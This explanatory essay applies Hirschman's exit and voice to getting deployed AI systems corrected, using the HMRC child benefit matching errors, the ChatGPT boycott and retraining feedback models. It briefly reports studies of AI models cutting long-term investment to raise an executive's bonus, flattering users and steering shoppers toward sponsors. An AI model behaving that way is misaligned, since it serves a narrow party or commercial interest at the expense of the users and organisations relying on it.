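# Exit and Voice as Feedback Channels for Correcting Misaligned AI in Use

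## What exit and voice are, and what correcting an AI system requires

People can respond to an organisation that serves them badly by leaving it, which is called exit, or by objecting, which is called voice. The economist Albert O. Hirschman paired the terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organisations and states decline and what makes them recover. Researchers now apply the terms to artificial intelligence, where the question is whether leaving or objecting gets a faulty system corrected.

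A subscriber who finds a chatbot unreliable can cancel and sign up with a rival the same evening. A parent in the United Kingdom whose child benefit stops because of a computer match can object but cannot switch, because HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, is the only body that pays it. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes one such mother. Home Office records showed her taking a flight, but she had never checked in because she was in hospital with sepsis.

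### What counts as a misaligned system in use

Researchers often define alignment as a property of the AI system itself. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) gives a canonical definition, in which aligning a system means encoding values or principles in it so that it reliably does what it ought to do, including following the instructions and preferences of its developers and users. Once an organisation uses the system on people, the test of alignment is how it affects them. A deployed AI system is misaligned when its behaviour persistently departs from the interests or lawful entitlements it ought to serve.

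*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) introduces a mathematical model of a population of people and AI agents, in which any two can be aligned on one matter and misaligned on another. Misalignment is therefore always relative to someone's interests and to some standard. For a benefits system, the law supplies the standard, since a parent either qualifies or does not. The standard for a chatbot is less definite. It consists of the provider's promises and whatever the user reasonably came for, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

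The child benefit scheme fits the definition of AI that the OECD adopted in 2019, though some readers will doubt that a system that matched two sets of records is AI. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reproduces the definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The OECD's incident monitor includes the scheme on similar grounds, in the entry *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), though the OECD does not present such entries as its official view. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case of an AI system pursuing a goal that diverged from the intended one. A definition limited to systems that learn from data would exclude the British scheme, but the problem of getting it corrected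 would be the same.

Misalignment is easy to confuse with random error because the two look identical in a single case. The mother with sepsis could have been the victim of one bad record, but the number of other families wrongly suspended is evidence against that. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* put legitimate claimants at 63 per cent of the parents whose payments HMRC had stopped. The outlet's counts of families wrongly suspended vary from about 13,700 to more than 17,000, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records 23,794 enquiries opened. On any of these figures, HMRC was wrong about more than half the families it pursued. Random errors do not cluster like that. The scheme kept reaching the same false conclusion about the same kinds of family because its travel data included bookings that nobody had used and missed some return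 journeys.

Properly establishing such a pattern requires a comparison. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials with eight frontier models from eight laboratories, in which the researchers varied whom the model reported to inside a company. Models that reported to the chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus was at stake. A placebo with no bearing on the relevant metric had no effect, which is good evidence that the bonus, not noise, caused the tendency. A parent whose payment was stopped has only one letter, with no placebo or other trials to compare it with.

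A bug that is soon fixed also differs from misalignment, because the people in charge remove it before it becomes a lasting feature of the system. For a while the child benefit scheme looked like such a case. According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, HMRC apologised after widespread press reports and said it would no longer stop payments before contacting parents. Families would have a month to confirm that they still lived in the country, and HMRC would streamline its 70-question form. These changes addressed the worst consequence of false matches but did not prevent the matches themselves. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC was to restart the scheme despite continuing concern about the accuracy of the travel data. The new safeguard may be enough, since it protects parents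 who answer in time, but those who miss the letter could still lose their money. Whether the bug counts as fixed depends on how many such parents there are.

People also complain about lawful policies that they simply dislike. Under the rules summarised in IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires*, claimants may lose child benefit if they spend more than eight weeks outside the UK, or twelve in exceptional circumstances. If a parent spends fourteen weeks abroad and loses the payment, their complaint is about the rule, which the software applied correctly. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users had come to treat as a companion, is a less clear case. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies the protest that followed under the tag #Keep4o, and takes the users' sense of loss seriously. But withdrawing a product is ordinarily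 a lawful business decision, and the protesters liked how the model behaved and objected to the company retiring it. Their protest was a form of voice, and perhaps justified, but it was not directed at a misaligned system.

Some researchers would draw this last line elsewhere. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or exacerbate undesirable societal trends in the setting where it operates. A system that carries out a harsh law with perfect accuracy would count as misaligned. This broader definition captures real harm, but it merges complaints about bad laws, which a legislature has to fix, with complaints about software that misapplies good laws, which the agency or its supplier can fix.

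### Who supplies the system, who uses it and who bears the result

A deployed system usually involves three parties. The provider builds or supplies it. The deployer, such as a benefits agency or an insurer, uses it on other people. The affected person is anyone its outputs act on, whether or not that person chose the system or pays for it. A chatbot subscriber is both the customer and the person who suffers from bad answers, but in other uses these are different people.

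| System | Provider | Deployer | Affected person | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | AI company | None apart from the subscriber | Subscriber | Subscriber |
| Face recognition bought by police | Software company | Police force | Anyone whose face the system scans | Police force |
| Child benefit travel checks | Home Office for the data, HMRC for the matching | HMRC | Parents who claim | HMRC or ministers |

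An earlier version of *Hard Choices* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) discusses a dispute over Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The system wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a risky task. Both points can be true, but a person whom the police stop because of a false match does not know what threshold the police chose, has no contract with Amazon and cannot cancel the police's contract.

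The split also affects what the organisations can learn from their own operating data. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets its deployer's goals, but not whether it serves the user's. The child benefit scheme did well by its deployer's measure. Early trials flagged around 2,600 cases, and officials estimated that the trials had prevented about £17 million in overpayments, according to IBTimes UK. That estimate measured money saved, and would not by itself have shown what a national roll-out would do to families who had never left.

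### Four steps from harm to correction

Engineers have a general word for information that returns to a system from its own results. Dobbe and colleagues define feedback as information about the results of a system's actions which can then serve as an input to future actions. Corrective feedback is a stricter notion, because the information has to end in a change to the system. It takes four steps:

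1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone sends a signal about it.
3. A party with power over the system receives the signal and understands what is wrong.
4. That party changes the system.

Correction can fail at any of these points. Child benefit claimants had little trouble noticing the error, because money they expected did not arrive. A job applicant whom a program ranks too low may never find out. Reporting the error was harder for claimants, because HMRC's form had 70 questions. Understanding the problem was harder still, because each completed form shows only where one family lives, and somebody has to read many forms together to conclude that the travel data are unreliable. Power to change the system was split between HMRC, which could and did alter its own procedure, and the Home Office, which supplied the records. The Detail and the Guardian had published a series of articles on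 the scheme, and The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that the National Audit Office then opened an inquiry. The order of events suggests that publicity influenced HMRC more than the forms did, though the two arrived together and their effects are hard to separate.

Understanding needs its own place in the chain because an organisation can receive complaints about a fault without recognising that they share a cause. Suppose a fault harms 10,000 people and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complaining. The chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent, but the organisation should expect only about ten. Spread over several months and several offices, ten complaints look just like ten random errors. Staff can answer them all, and even compensate everyone who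 complained, yet leave the fault in place for the other 9,990 people.

### Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's book is mostly about the later part of that chain, where managers take notice and act. It grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. Lorries were taking traffic from them, even bulky cargo such as groundnuts grown some eight hundred miles from the ports. This competition should have forced the railways to improve, but they kept performing badly. Hirschman argued that exit did not worry the railways' managers because they could count on the national treasury to cover their losses. An angry public with no other means of transport might have worried them, but the shippers most likely to protest had already moved to the roads.

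The railway case is a single observation, with no similar railway free of competition for comparison, so it shows how exit can fail but not how often it does. Hirschman still thought exit could be useful. A firm whose quality slips must lose enough revenue for its managers to notice, but keep enough to pay for repairs, so it needs a mix of alert and inert customers. The alert customers leave early, and without them the managers would never learn of the lapse. The inert customers stay, which keeps a temporary lapse from bankrupting the firm before it can recover.

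The effect of customers leaving depends on who leaves as well as how many. When a price rises, the first to leave are the buyers who barely thought the product worth the old price. Hirschman argued that when quality falls, the first to leave can instead be the people who care most about the product, provided that a better alternative is available at a higher price. In his main example, public schools decline and the parents most concerned about education are the first to pay for private ones, so the public schools lose the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, those parents stay and complain.

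This led Hirschman to the idea of a lazy monopoly, which cares more about avoiding effort than about squeezing its customers for profit, the usual worry about monopolists. A little competition makes life easier for such an organisation, because its most demanding customers go elsewhere and stop complaining to it. A postal service can stay slow if everyone in a hurry has a faster alternative. The customers who remain are those with the least money or the least inclination to fight.

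Even vigorous competition can fail to improve products. If several firms make products with the same defect, disappointed customers switch from one firm to another. Each firm gains about as many buyers as it loses, so revenue stays level and managers see no warning. Hirschman thought that competition in such a market could be convenient for producers, because it kept customers busy looking for a better brand when they might have been demanding improvements.

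Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay longer than their dissatisfaction alone would warrant. It can therefore delay exit and make voice more likely, especially among people who expect someone to listen. Hirschman thought loyalty most useful where a close substitute is available, because the best critics would otherwise leave at once. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) describes loyalty as typically understood to be the absence of exit and voice. That usage omits the effect Hirschman described when he wrote that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice" (quoted in Frey and Schneider, *Effective Voice*, 2020).

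Exit and voice can both weaken and strengthen each other. When exit is easy, the people who would have complained leave instead, but a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* cites the boycott, in which customers leave and say why, as a case of the two reinforcing each other. Hirschman offered no formula for the right balance and warned that any balance would tend to be unstable. Economists received his book coolly at first, as Frey and Schneider recount, while scholars of the media, cities, labour and migration took it up.

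Two of Hirschman's assumptions fit AI systems poorly. He assumes that customers notice a decline because they remember better service, but a person whom an algorithm assesses only once has nothing to compare the assessment with. He also assumes that customers pay the firm. Frey and Schneider observe that on an online platform funded by advertising, a user who quits one community in disgust may even benefit the company, which can add the departure to the profile it holds for advertisers.

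### Exit and voice as questions for developers

Dobbe and colleagues applied Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice to the design of AI systems. They start from what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, in which the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that they can't be ranked on a common scale. They find such choices throughout development, from deciding whom to include when setting a system's purpose, through selecting what the model represents, to testing whether it works as specified and behaves safely in its real setting. At the stage they call integration, when an organisation puts the system into use, the dilemma is between exit and voice.

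At that point they want developers and managers to say whether people can withdraw fully, what people risk by withdrawing, whether a competing system exists, and what assurances people have about their data after they leave. On voice, they ask whether people have clear channels for proposals and regular chances to use them, whether anyone considers and tests the proposals, and whether the people affected hear what happened. A named person must also be responsible for reducing the harm when the system fails. Few complaint forms require a developer to say what happened to the complaints, but an honest answer to these questions would.

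The channels must also accept dissent, which Dobbe and colleagues define as purposive feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the grounds on which people had agreed what the system should do. For example, HMRC's form is designed to take proof of a parent's address, but it may have no box for a parent who dissents by saying that an airline booking is no evidence of emigration.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Dobbe and colleagues asked whether "users" could leave or be heard. In the 2021 version, they asked about stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly. This reverses the answer about exit for Rekognition, since a police force can easily drop the product but the people it scans cannot. In 2020 they also linked exit to markets and voice to politics, and wanted administrators to state explicitly whether they were treating people as consumers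 or as citizens. By 2021 they held that people are both at once, and pointed to social media, where growing dependence has made exit less likely and voice more necessary.

The framework is an untested set of questions, and some of its own examples are weak. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that one way to preserve voice is a default user agreement that contractors must relay to anyone whose data the system will use. This informs people but gives them no way to reply. In the child benefit case, a parent can escape the checks only by giving up the benefit, so correction depends entirely on voice. Dobbe and colleagues accept that voice needs power behind it and call for democratic oversight with "the teeth" to deal with hazards as they emerge, but they do not say who should hold that power.

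### Voice that binds and voice that persuades

Writing about online communities, Frey and Schneider draw a distinction that Hirschman did not make, between affective voice, which expresses feeling and is meant to move its hearers, and effective voice, which "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes". A viral complaint is affective voice, and a vote to remove a moderator is effective voice. They argue that online platforms have made affective voice very easy to express but offer almost no effective voice. A "like" or "mute" button can even hide this lack, because pressing it changes what one user sees but decides nothing for the community.

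Voice is "effective" when the procedure gives it binding force, whether or not it achieves anything. Frey and Schneider give one example of effective voice that failed and one of non-binding voice that succeeded. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30 per cent of active users, about 60 million people, took part. About 600,000 voted, one per cent of the number required. At Reddit, moderators had no formal power over the company, but their revolt forced out its chief executive. HMRC's change of procedure after the press reports resembles the Reddit case, because the newspaper articles did not oblige it to act.

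Binding rules also differ in which of the four steps they guarantee. On Madrid's online platform CONSUL, the city council must consider any proposal supported by one per cent of the city's population, but it may still decline to act. Facebook's vote would have settled the change itself if enough people had voted. A successful appeal against a stopped benefit can compel the agency to pay a particular parent, but the agency can fully comply without changing the matching rule that stopped the payment, and the rule will then stop payments to other parents in the same position.

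## What a provider learns when users leave

Exit, unlike an appeal, needs nobody's agreement. When a customer cancels, the provider loses revenue whether or not it accepts the customer's reasons. The case for leaving the correction of AI systems to the market rests on that pressure, and it has five premises:

1. Users notice that the system is working against them.
2. They trace the problem to the system.
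3. They leave because of it.
4. The provider sees the departures and can tell what caused them.
5. Fixing the cause pays.

When all five hold, a provider that cares about profit will correct the system without a regulator telling it to. Not every user has to behave this way. Hirschman's alert customers would be enough, as long as the provider notices losing them.

### Testing the argument

Users easily notice some faults. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, recounts that after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, ChatGPT flattered people so much that many called it unusable. Commercial steering is harder to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly labelled one in five products as sponsored and asked people to choose among them. People who used an ordinary search page chose a sponsored product 22.4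 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The figure was 26.8 per cent with a chat agent that only put sponsored items first, and subtle persuasion raised it by another 13.8 points. A single shopper cannot compare these rates, and more than half of those who chose a sponsored product after subtle persuasion would probably have chosen one on the search page too.

A defender of markets can reply that rivals will notice faults for users, which is a good reply when a rival can see the fault from outside and does not share it. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits Anthropic's advertisements with an 11 per cent rise in Claude's daily users.

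Users who notice a bad result must also correctly identify what caused it. Speech recognisers make more errors with minority accents, but a speaker whose words are repeatedly misrecognised may suspect the microphone. A shopper who regrets a purchase will probably blame the manufacturer before the chatbot that recommended it. Users can identify the cause most easily when they see one company's product do the whole job, as with a chatbot subscription.

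Even users who blame the system may stay for a while. *Stay or Stray* (2026), a mathematical study of recommendation systems, assumes that people tolerate mediocre recommendations and change their habits only after a sustained drop in quality. By then the provider may have updated the system several times, and the departures may coincide with an update that didn't cause them.

Working out why people left is harder than counting them. Suppose an assistant has a million users and would normally lose a quarter of them over some period. (The analytics firm Apptopia estimated a churn rate of 25 per cent for ChatGPT, the lowest in EMARKETER's comparison.) If a fault affects one user in a hundred and doubles their chance of leaving, departures rise from 250,000 to 252,500, or by 1 per cent. A price change or a rival's new model could easily have a larger effect.

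The provider's best tool here is an experiment in which it repairs the fault for a random half of its users. It should then see about 125,000 departures in that half and 126,250 in the other, a gap nearly three times the standard error. A large company can therefore measure quite precisely how much a fault contributes to departures. But it can run the test only once it suspects a particular feature, and it could not identify that feature from the departures alone.

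Fixing a fault may cost a provider more than losing the users who leave over it. Sensor Tower (2026), an app analytics firm, estimated Claude's mobile revenue per US user at $2.76 in May 2026. If that is a monthly figure, and typical, losing 2,500 users would cost a provider about $83,000 over a year, which may not cover the salary of the engineer who fixes the fault. A provider has more financial reason to fix a fault that frightens business customers or damages its brand, and less to fix one that earns money, such as an assistant steering shoppers towards sponsors who pay for it to do so. Some users also want behaviour that others consider harmful, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users when they objected to its replacement.

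### The departures from ChatGPT after the Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 many people left ChatGPT within a few days and said publicly why. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the agreement contained the same core safeguards that Anthropic had demanded. Users on Reddit and X still spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides for moving to Claude.

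The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. US downloads fell 13 per cent that day and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but they had risen 14 per cent on Friday, so Sunday's total was only about 6 per cent below Thursday's. Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Claude was growing from a small base, since ChatGPT's mobile audience was still sixty times larger.

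OpenAI changed the agreement within three days. A 2 March update to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says new language rules out domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance using commercially bought personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*). This was only a partial fix. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, noted that Altman mentioned no change on lethal autonomous weapons, and The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled messages had only raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wants.

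The amendment is hard to credit to the uninstalls, because three days is too soon for lost subscriptions to have affected revenue much, and OpenAI was under other kinds of pressure. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 per cent on the Saturday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the change to widespread backlash over surveillance, and reported that the deal itself had looked shaky while those concerns remained. The new wording also addressed a specific objection, which users cannot convey by uninstalling an app. Exit may well have added urgency, but OpenAI learned what to amend from people who stated their objection.

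The cause was also unusually easy to identify. OpenAI had announced a corporate decision on a known date, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT's answers changed that weekend. Users did not have to detect anything in the model's behaviour or work out which company was responsible, and OpenAI did not have to guess why they were angry. If the model had instead begun to give slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, users would have had no announcement to react to, and OpenAI would have had no slogan to explain why they left. The episode therefore shows market pressure operating when noticing, tracing and explaining the problem took almost no effort, and it provides little evidence about hidden faults.

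The amendment did not quickly bring departures back to normal. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), reports that weekly ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States peaked at roughly 200 per cent above their average on 9–15 March, a week after the new wording. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then led every day up to the analysis in June, though by much less than before.

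Any longer-term effect of the boycott is hard to separate from trends already under way. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in May, so the boycott did not stop its growth. Its market share fell to 46.4 per cent by the end of May, according to Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half…* (2026), but its US share had already fallen steeply in the year before the agreement, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Pearl lists other changes in the same months, including the introduction of ads in ChatGPT, a turn towards business customers and the closure of OpenAI's video app, Sora. A Sensor Tower analyst cited in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) credited the rivals' growth to better models and more positive sentiment. The boycott probably sped up a shift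 that had already begun, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Why a rise in uninstalls is not a share of users

A rise of 295 per cent means that Saturday's uninstalls were 3.95 times Friday's. Lee doesn't say how many people uninstalled the app on Friday, so the rise doesn't show what share of users left. If one user in 10,000 uninstalled it on Friday, about four in 10,000 did on Saturday, but if Friday's figure was one in 1,000, Saturday's was about four in 1,000.

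Lee's 9 per cent seems to be the average day-to-day change in the number of uninstalls. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* compared the 295 per cent with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", which would mean that ChatGPT ordinarily lost 9 per cent of its users every day. At that rate, 94 per cent of them would be gone within thirty days. Lee's figure also doesn't show that uninstalls were rising steadily, because averaging percentage changes overstates growth. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50 and −33 per cent, which average about +8 per cent despite no overall increase.

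Daily use is a better guide to how many people left. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but Lee also puts them only 2 per cent below the previous week, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend lull. She reports a larger weekly drop of 17 per cent in US visits to the ChatGPT website, but her dates compare a Sunday with a Monday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel the account, and the person may keep using ChatGPT in a browser or forget to stop paying.

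QuitGPT, the group that organised the boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants in early March. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total covered people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or merely shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost under 0.3 per cent of its 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". That is a fair judgment about revenue, but OpenAI still amended its Pentagon agreement, so a company may respond to a threat to its reputation long before lost subscriptions matter financially.

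### When a system learns from the users who stay

A manager who misreads a wave of cancellations can call a few former customers and ask why they left. Automatic retraining on current users' data has no such step, and the people the model served worst are the most likely to be missing from that data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analyzed the consequences in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*.

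Their users belong to several groups, and the provider does not know who belongs to which. In each round the provider fits a model that minimises the average loss, where loss is a number measuring how badly the model serves someone. Some users leave, new ones join, and the provider retrains on whoever is there. The expected size of group k follows the rule

λₖ(next round) = λₖ(now) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the number of users in the group, Rₖ is their average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction who stay and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the loss rises. A small group contributes little to the overall average loss, so the model fits it poorly and more of its members leave, which reduces its contribution further in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues call the initial gap representation disparity, and its growth over time disparity amplification.

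A small example, based on one of theirs but with a simpler retention rule, shows how this looks to the provider. An assistant has a single setting, θ, for the formality of its replies. Group A prefers +1 and group B prefers −1, and each user's loss, R, is the squared distance between θ and their preferred setting. Average loss is lowest when θ is the average of current users' preferred settings. Each round, a fraction 1 − R/4 of each group stays and 250 people join it. With 1,000 users in each group, θ is 0, a quarter of each group leaves, and newcomers exactly replace them. Suppose instead that the assistant starts with 1,200 users in A and 800 in B.

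| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Setting θ | Loss in A | Loss in B | Departures from A | Departures from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 800 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 192 | 288 |
| 2 | 1,258 | 762 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.55 | 179 | 296 |
| 3 | 1,329 | 716 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.69 | 163 | 302 |
| After round 3 | 1,416 | 664 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.85 | – | – |

A provider that looked only at totals would see its users increase from 2,000 to 2,080, departures per round drop from 480 to 465, and the average loss fall from 0.96 to 0.87, even though the assistant serves group B worse in every round. If the process continues, the setting approaches +1 and group B shrinks to each round's 250 newcomers, nearly all of whom leave immediately.

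Hashimoto and colleagues also derived a condition under which an even balance cannot last. For k groups of equal size and equal loss R, the balance is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

The quantity ρ measures how much a small shift in the mix of users can raise a group's loss once the provider refits the model. It is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L stacks the gradients of the groups' losses and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. On the right-hand side, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users who leave in each round, and −ν′(R) is how sharply retention drops as loss rises. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 2, so even a tiny imbalance grows. In the original version of the example, the fraction who stay is e^(−R) and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so a tiny imbalance still grows.

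Under this condition, the spiral will not start if one model can serve both groups without a trade-off, because ρ is then close to zero. This seriously limits how far the result applies to current chatbots, which can adapt their replies to each person and don't need one setting that suits everybody. High turnover also helps prevent the spiral, because newcomers keep bringing the smaller group back into the data. The balance is most fragile when users respond sharply to quality. The market-discipline argument depends on that responsiveness, but when a system learns from the users who remain, customers who leave promptly can make it worse for the minority.

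Hashimoto and colleagues tested a remedy called distributionally robust optimisation, which gives extra weight to the users with the highest losses and does not require the provider to know anyone's group. They tested it with people on text autocomplete. They sorted 366,361 tweets by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English, then trained ten simple next-word models on different mixtures of the two, five with ordinary training and five with the remedy. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 1,000 workers each copied ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one model. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. When Hashimoto and colleagues fed these answers into the retention rule, the remedy raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its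 retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse.

The workers in this experiment typed assigned tweets, perhaps in a dialect that was not their own, and said whether they would stop using the keyboard. None of them abandoned a product they had chosen, and saying they would leave had no consequences for them. Their answers are still reasonable evidence that prediction quality affects willingness to stay. The spiral over many rounds is a simulation based on those answers, because a live experiment would have been too expensive.

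### Leaving for another provider

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who can switch between providers, rather than only stay or leave. Each provider retrains on the users it has, and each group of users gradually moves towards the provider that serves it better. The paper proves that under these rules the total loss across all users never rises, and that stable outcomes almost always have each group settled with a single provider. This is encouraging for the market-discipline argument, since a group that one company neglects can become another company's core customers.

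The total loss can still settle far from its minimum. In a version of one of their examples, two providers serve three groups that want settings of 0, 1 and 5 and make up 45, 45 and 10 per cent of users. One provider serves only the group that wants 0. The other serves everyone else, and its best compromise is 1.73. The small group then has a loss of about 10.7, but it stays because its loss with the other provider would be 25. No group has a reason to move, so neither provider sees any departures. The average loss would fall from 1.31 to 0.225 if one provider chose 0.5 for the two large groups and the other chose 5 for the small one, but the providers will not reach those settings through small steps.

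Adding providers reduces the total loss across user groups, but it can increase the loss for some of them, as it did when Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups. Even when the total loss is as low as possible, a small enough group can have an arbitrarily high loss because it contributes so little to the total.

*Stay or Stray* extends this line of work to recommendation systems with a majority and a minority of users. It tracks how likely each kind of user is to use the system, and lets those rates change together with the model. A provider that counts only cancellations would miss people who keep their accounts but use the system less often.

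### What the number of departures can convey

A rise in departures that the provider cannot explain by the season, the price or a rival's launch is decent evidence that something is wrong. The provider can also multiply the number of extra departures by revenue per user to estimate what the problem costs, which a complaint seldom makes possible. But it cannot tell from that number what the fault is or whom it harms. The provider in the example could not have seen what was happening to group B without knowing who belonged to it, and companies often lack that information or have good reasons not to collect it. They can ask people why they are cancelling, but that feedback comes through voice rather than exit.

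## Switching costs and market concentration

A user can notice a fault, correctly blame the chatbot and still stay, because moving to a rival takes time and means giving things up. Economists call everything a user must spend or lose in the move a switching cost. Let d be how much better the rival would be each month, in money, T the number of months the user expects to need such a service, and S the switching cost. The user moves only if

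d × T > S

Suppose two assistants each cost $20 a month and do work that a subscriber values at $50 a month. The subscriber expects to need one for a year and puts the cost of switching at $120, mostly for hours spent explaining old projects to a new system. If the current assistant gets worse, the subscriber stays until its work is worth less than $40, a fifth below its original value, because a rival that is $10 a month better only just repays the $120 over twelve months. With a million such subscribers, the provider could make the service worth $9 a month less to each of them, a total loss of $9 million a month, and see no change in cancellations.

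Real users have different switching costs, so some will leave sooner than others. If those costs are spread evenly between nothing and $240, a loss of $5 a month leads everyone whose cost is below $60 to leave, which is a quarter of users. They will mostly be recent arrivals and people with simple needs. Long-standing users can best tell that a service has declined, but they also have the most to lose by leaving. In Hirschman's school example, the parents who cared most about quality left first, but when an assistant accumulates a user's history, its best-informed critics may be among the last to leave.

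### Invest, then harvest

Firms that expect customers to become attached have a reason to treat new and established customers differently. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, trace the resulting "invest then harvest" pattern to 1988 work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro. In the example above, suppose serving a subscriber costs $15 a month and rivals charge exactly that. A provider can charge an established subscriber almost $25 and collect about $120 extra over a year. Competing firms foresee this profit and spend it in advance on winning customers, perhaps by charging $5 a month in the first year. Over two years the subscriber pays an average of $15 a month, the same as without lock-in.

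Switching costs need not leave customers worse off on price if they can foresee later price increases. But a provider can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality slip, for instance by leaving a fault unrepaired or letting sponsors steer recommendations, and new customers cannot easily factor this in when they sign up. When everyone gets the same product, the need to attract new users discourages this, because whatever exploits existing users also puts off new ones. The deterrent is weaker when a fault becomes noticeable only after months of use.

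The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Huang reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each raised their US advertising spending by more than 800 per cent in a year, and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) notes that prices for businesses kept falling through the autumn. Both are signs of investment. But the number of ads in ChatGPT rose more than sevenfold between March and May, which could be harvesting or a way to pay for the free service. Firms should be more tempted to harvest as the supply of new users runs down, and Sunil's *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (2026) reports that growth in AI app downloads and spending had already slowed by the middle of the year.

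### What holds consumers, businesses and public bodies

For a consumer, much of the switching cost can come from what the assistant remembers. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe an imbalance that arises when one party to a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history far better than the other. They focus on services that log conversations and use the logs later, and whose users could not reconstruct the history unaided. They expect the imbalance to matter most in long, high-stakes relationships that span several parts of a person's life, and less where users can see and delete what the system keeps. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this, but it implies that S rises with use, since someone who has spent two years telling an assistant about their health, job and family cannot write it all out again for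 a competitor.

The same imbalance can weaken voice. In one of Dorri and Zwick's scenarios, when a customer contests a loan refusal, the provider cites archived conversations, but the customer has no comparable record.

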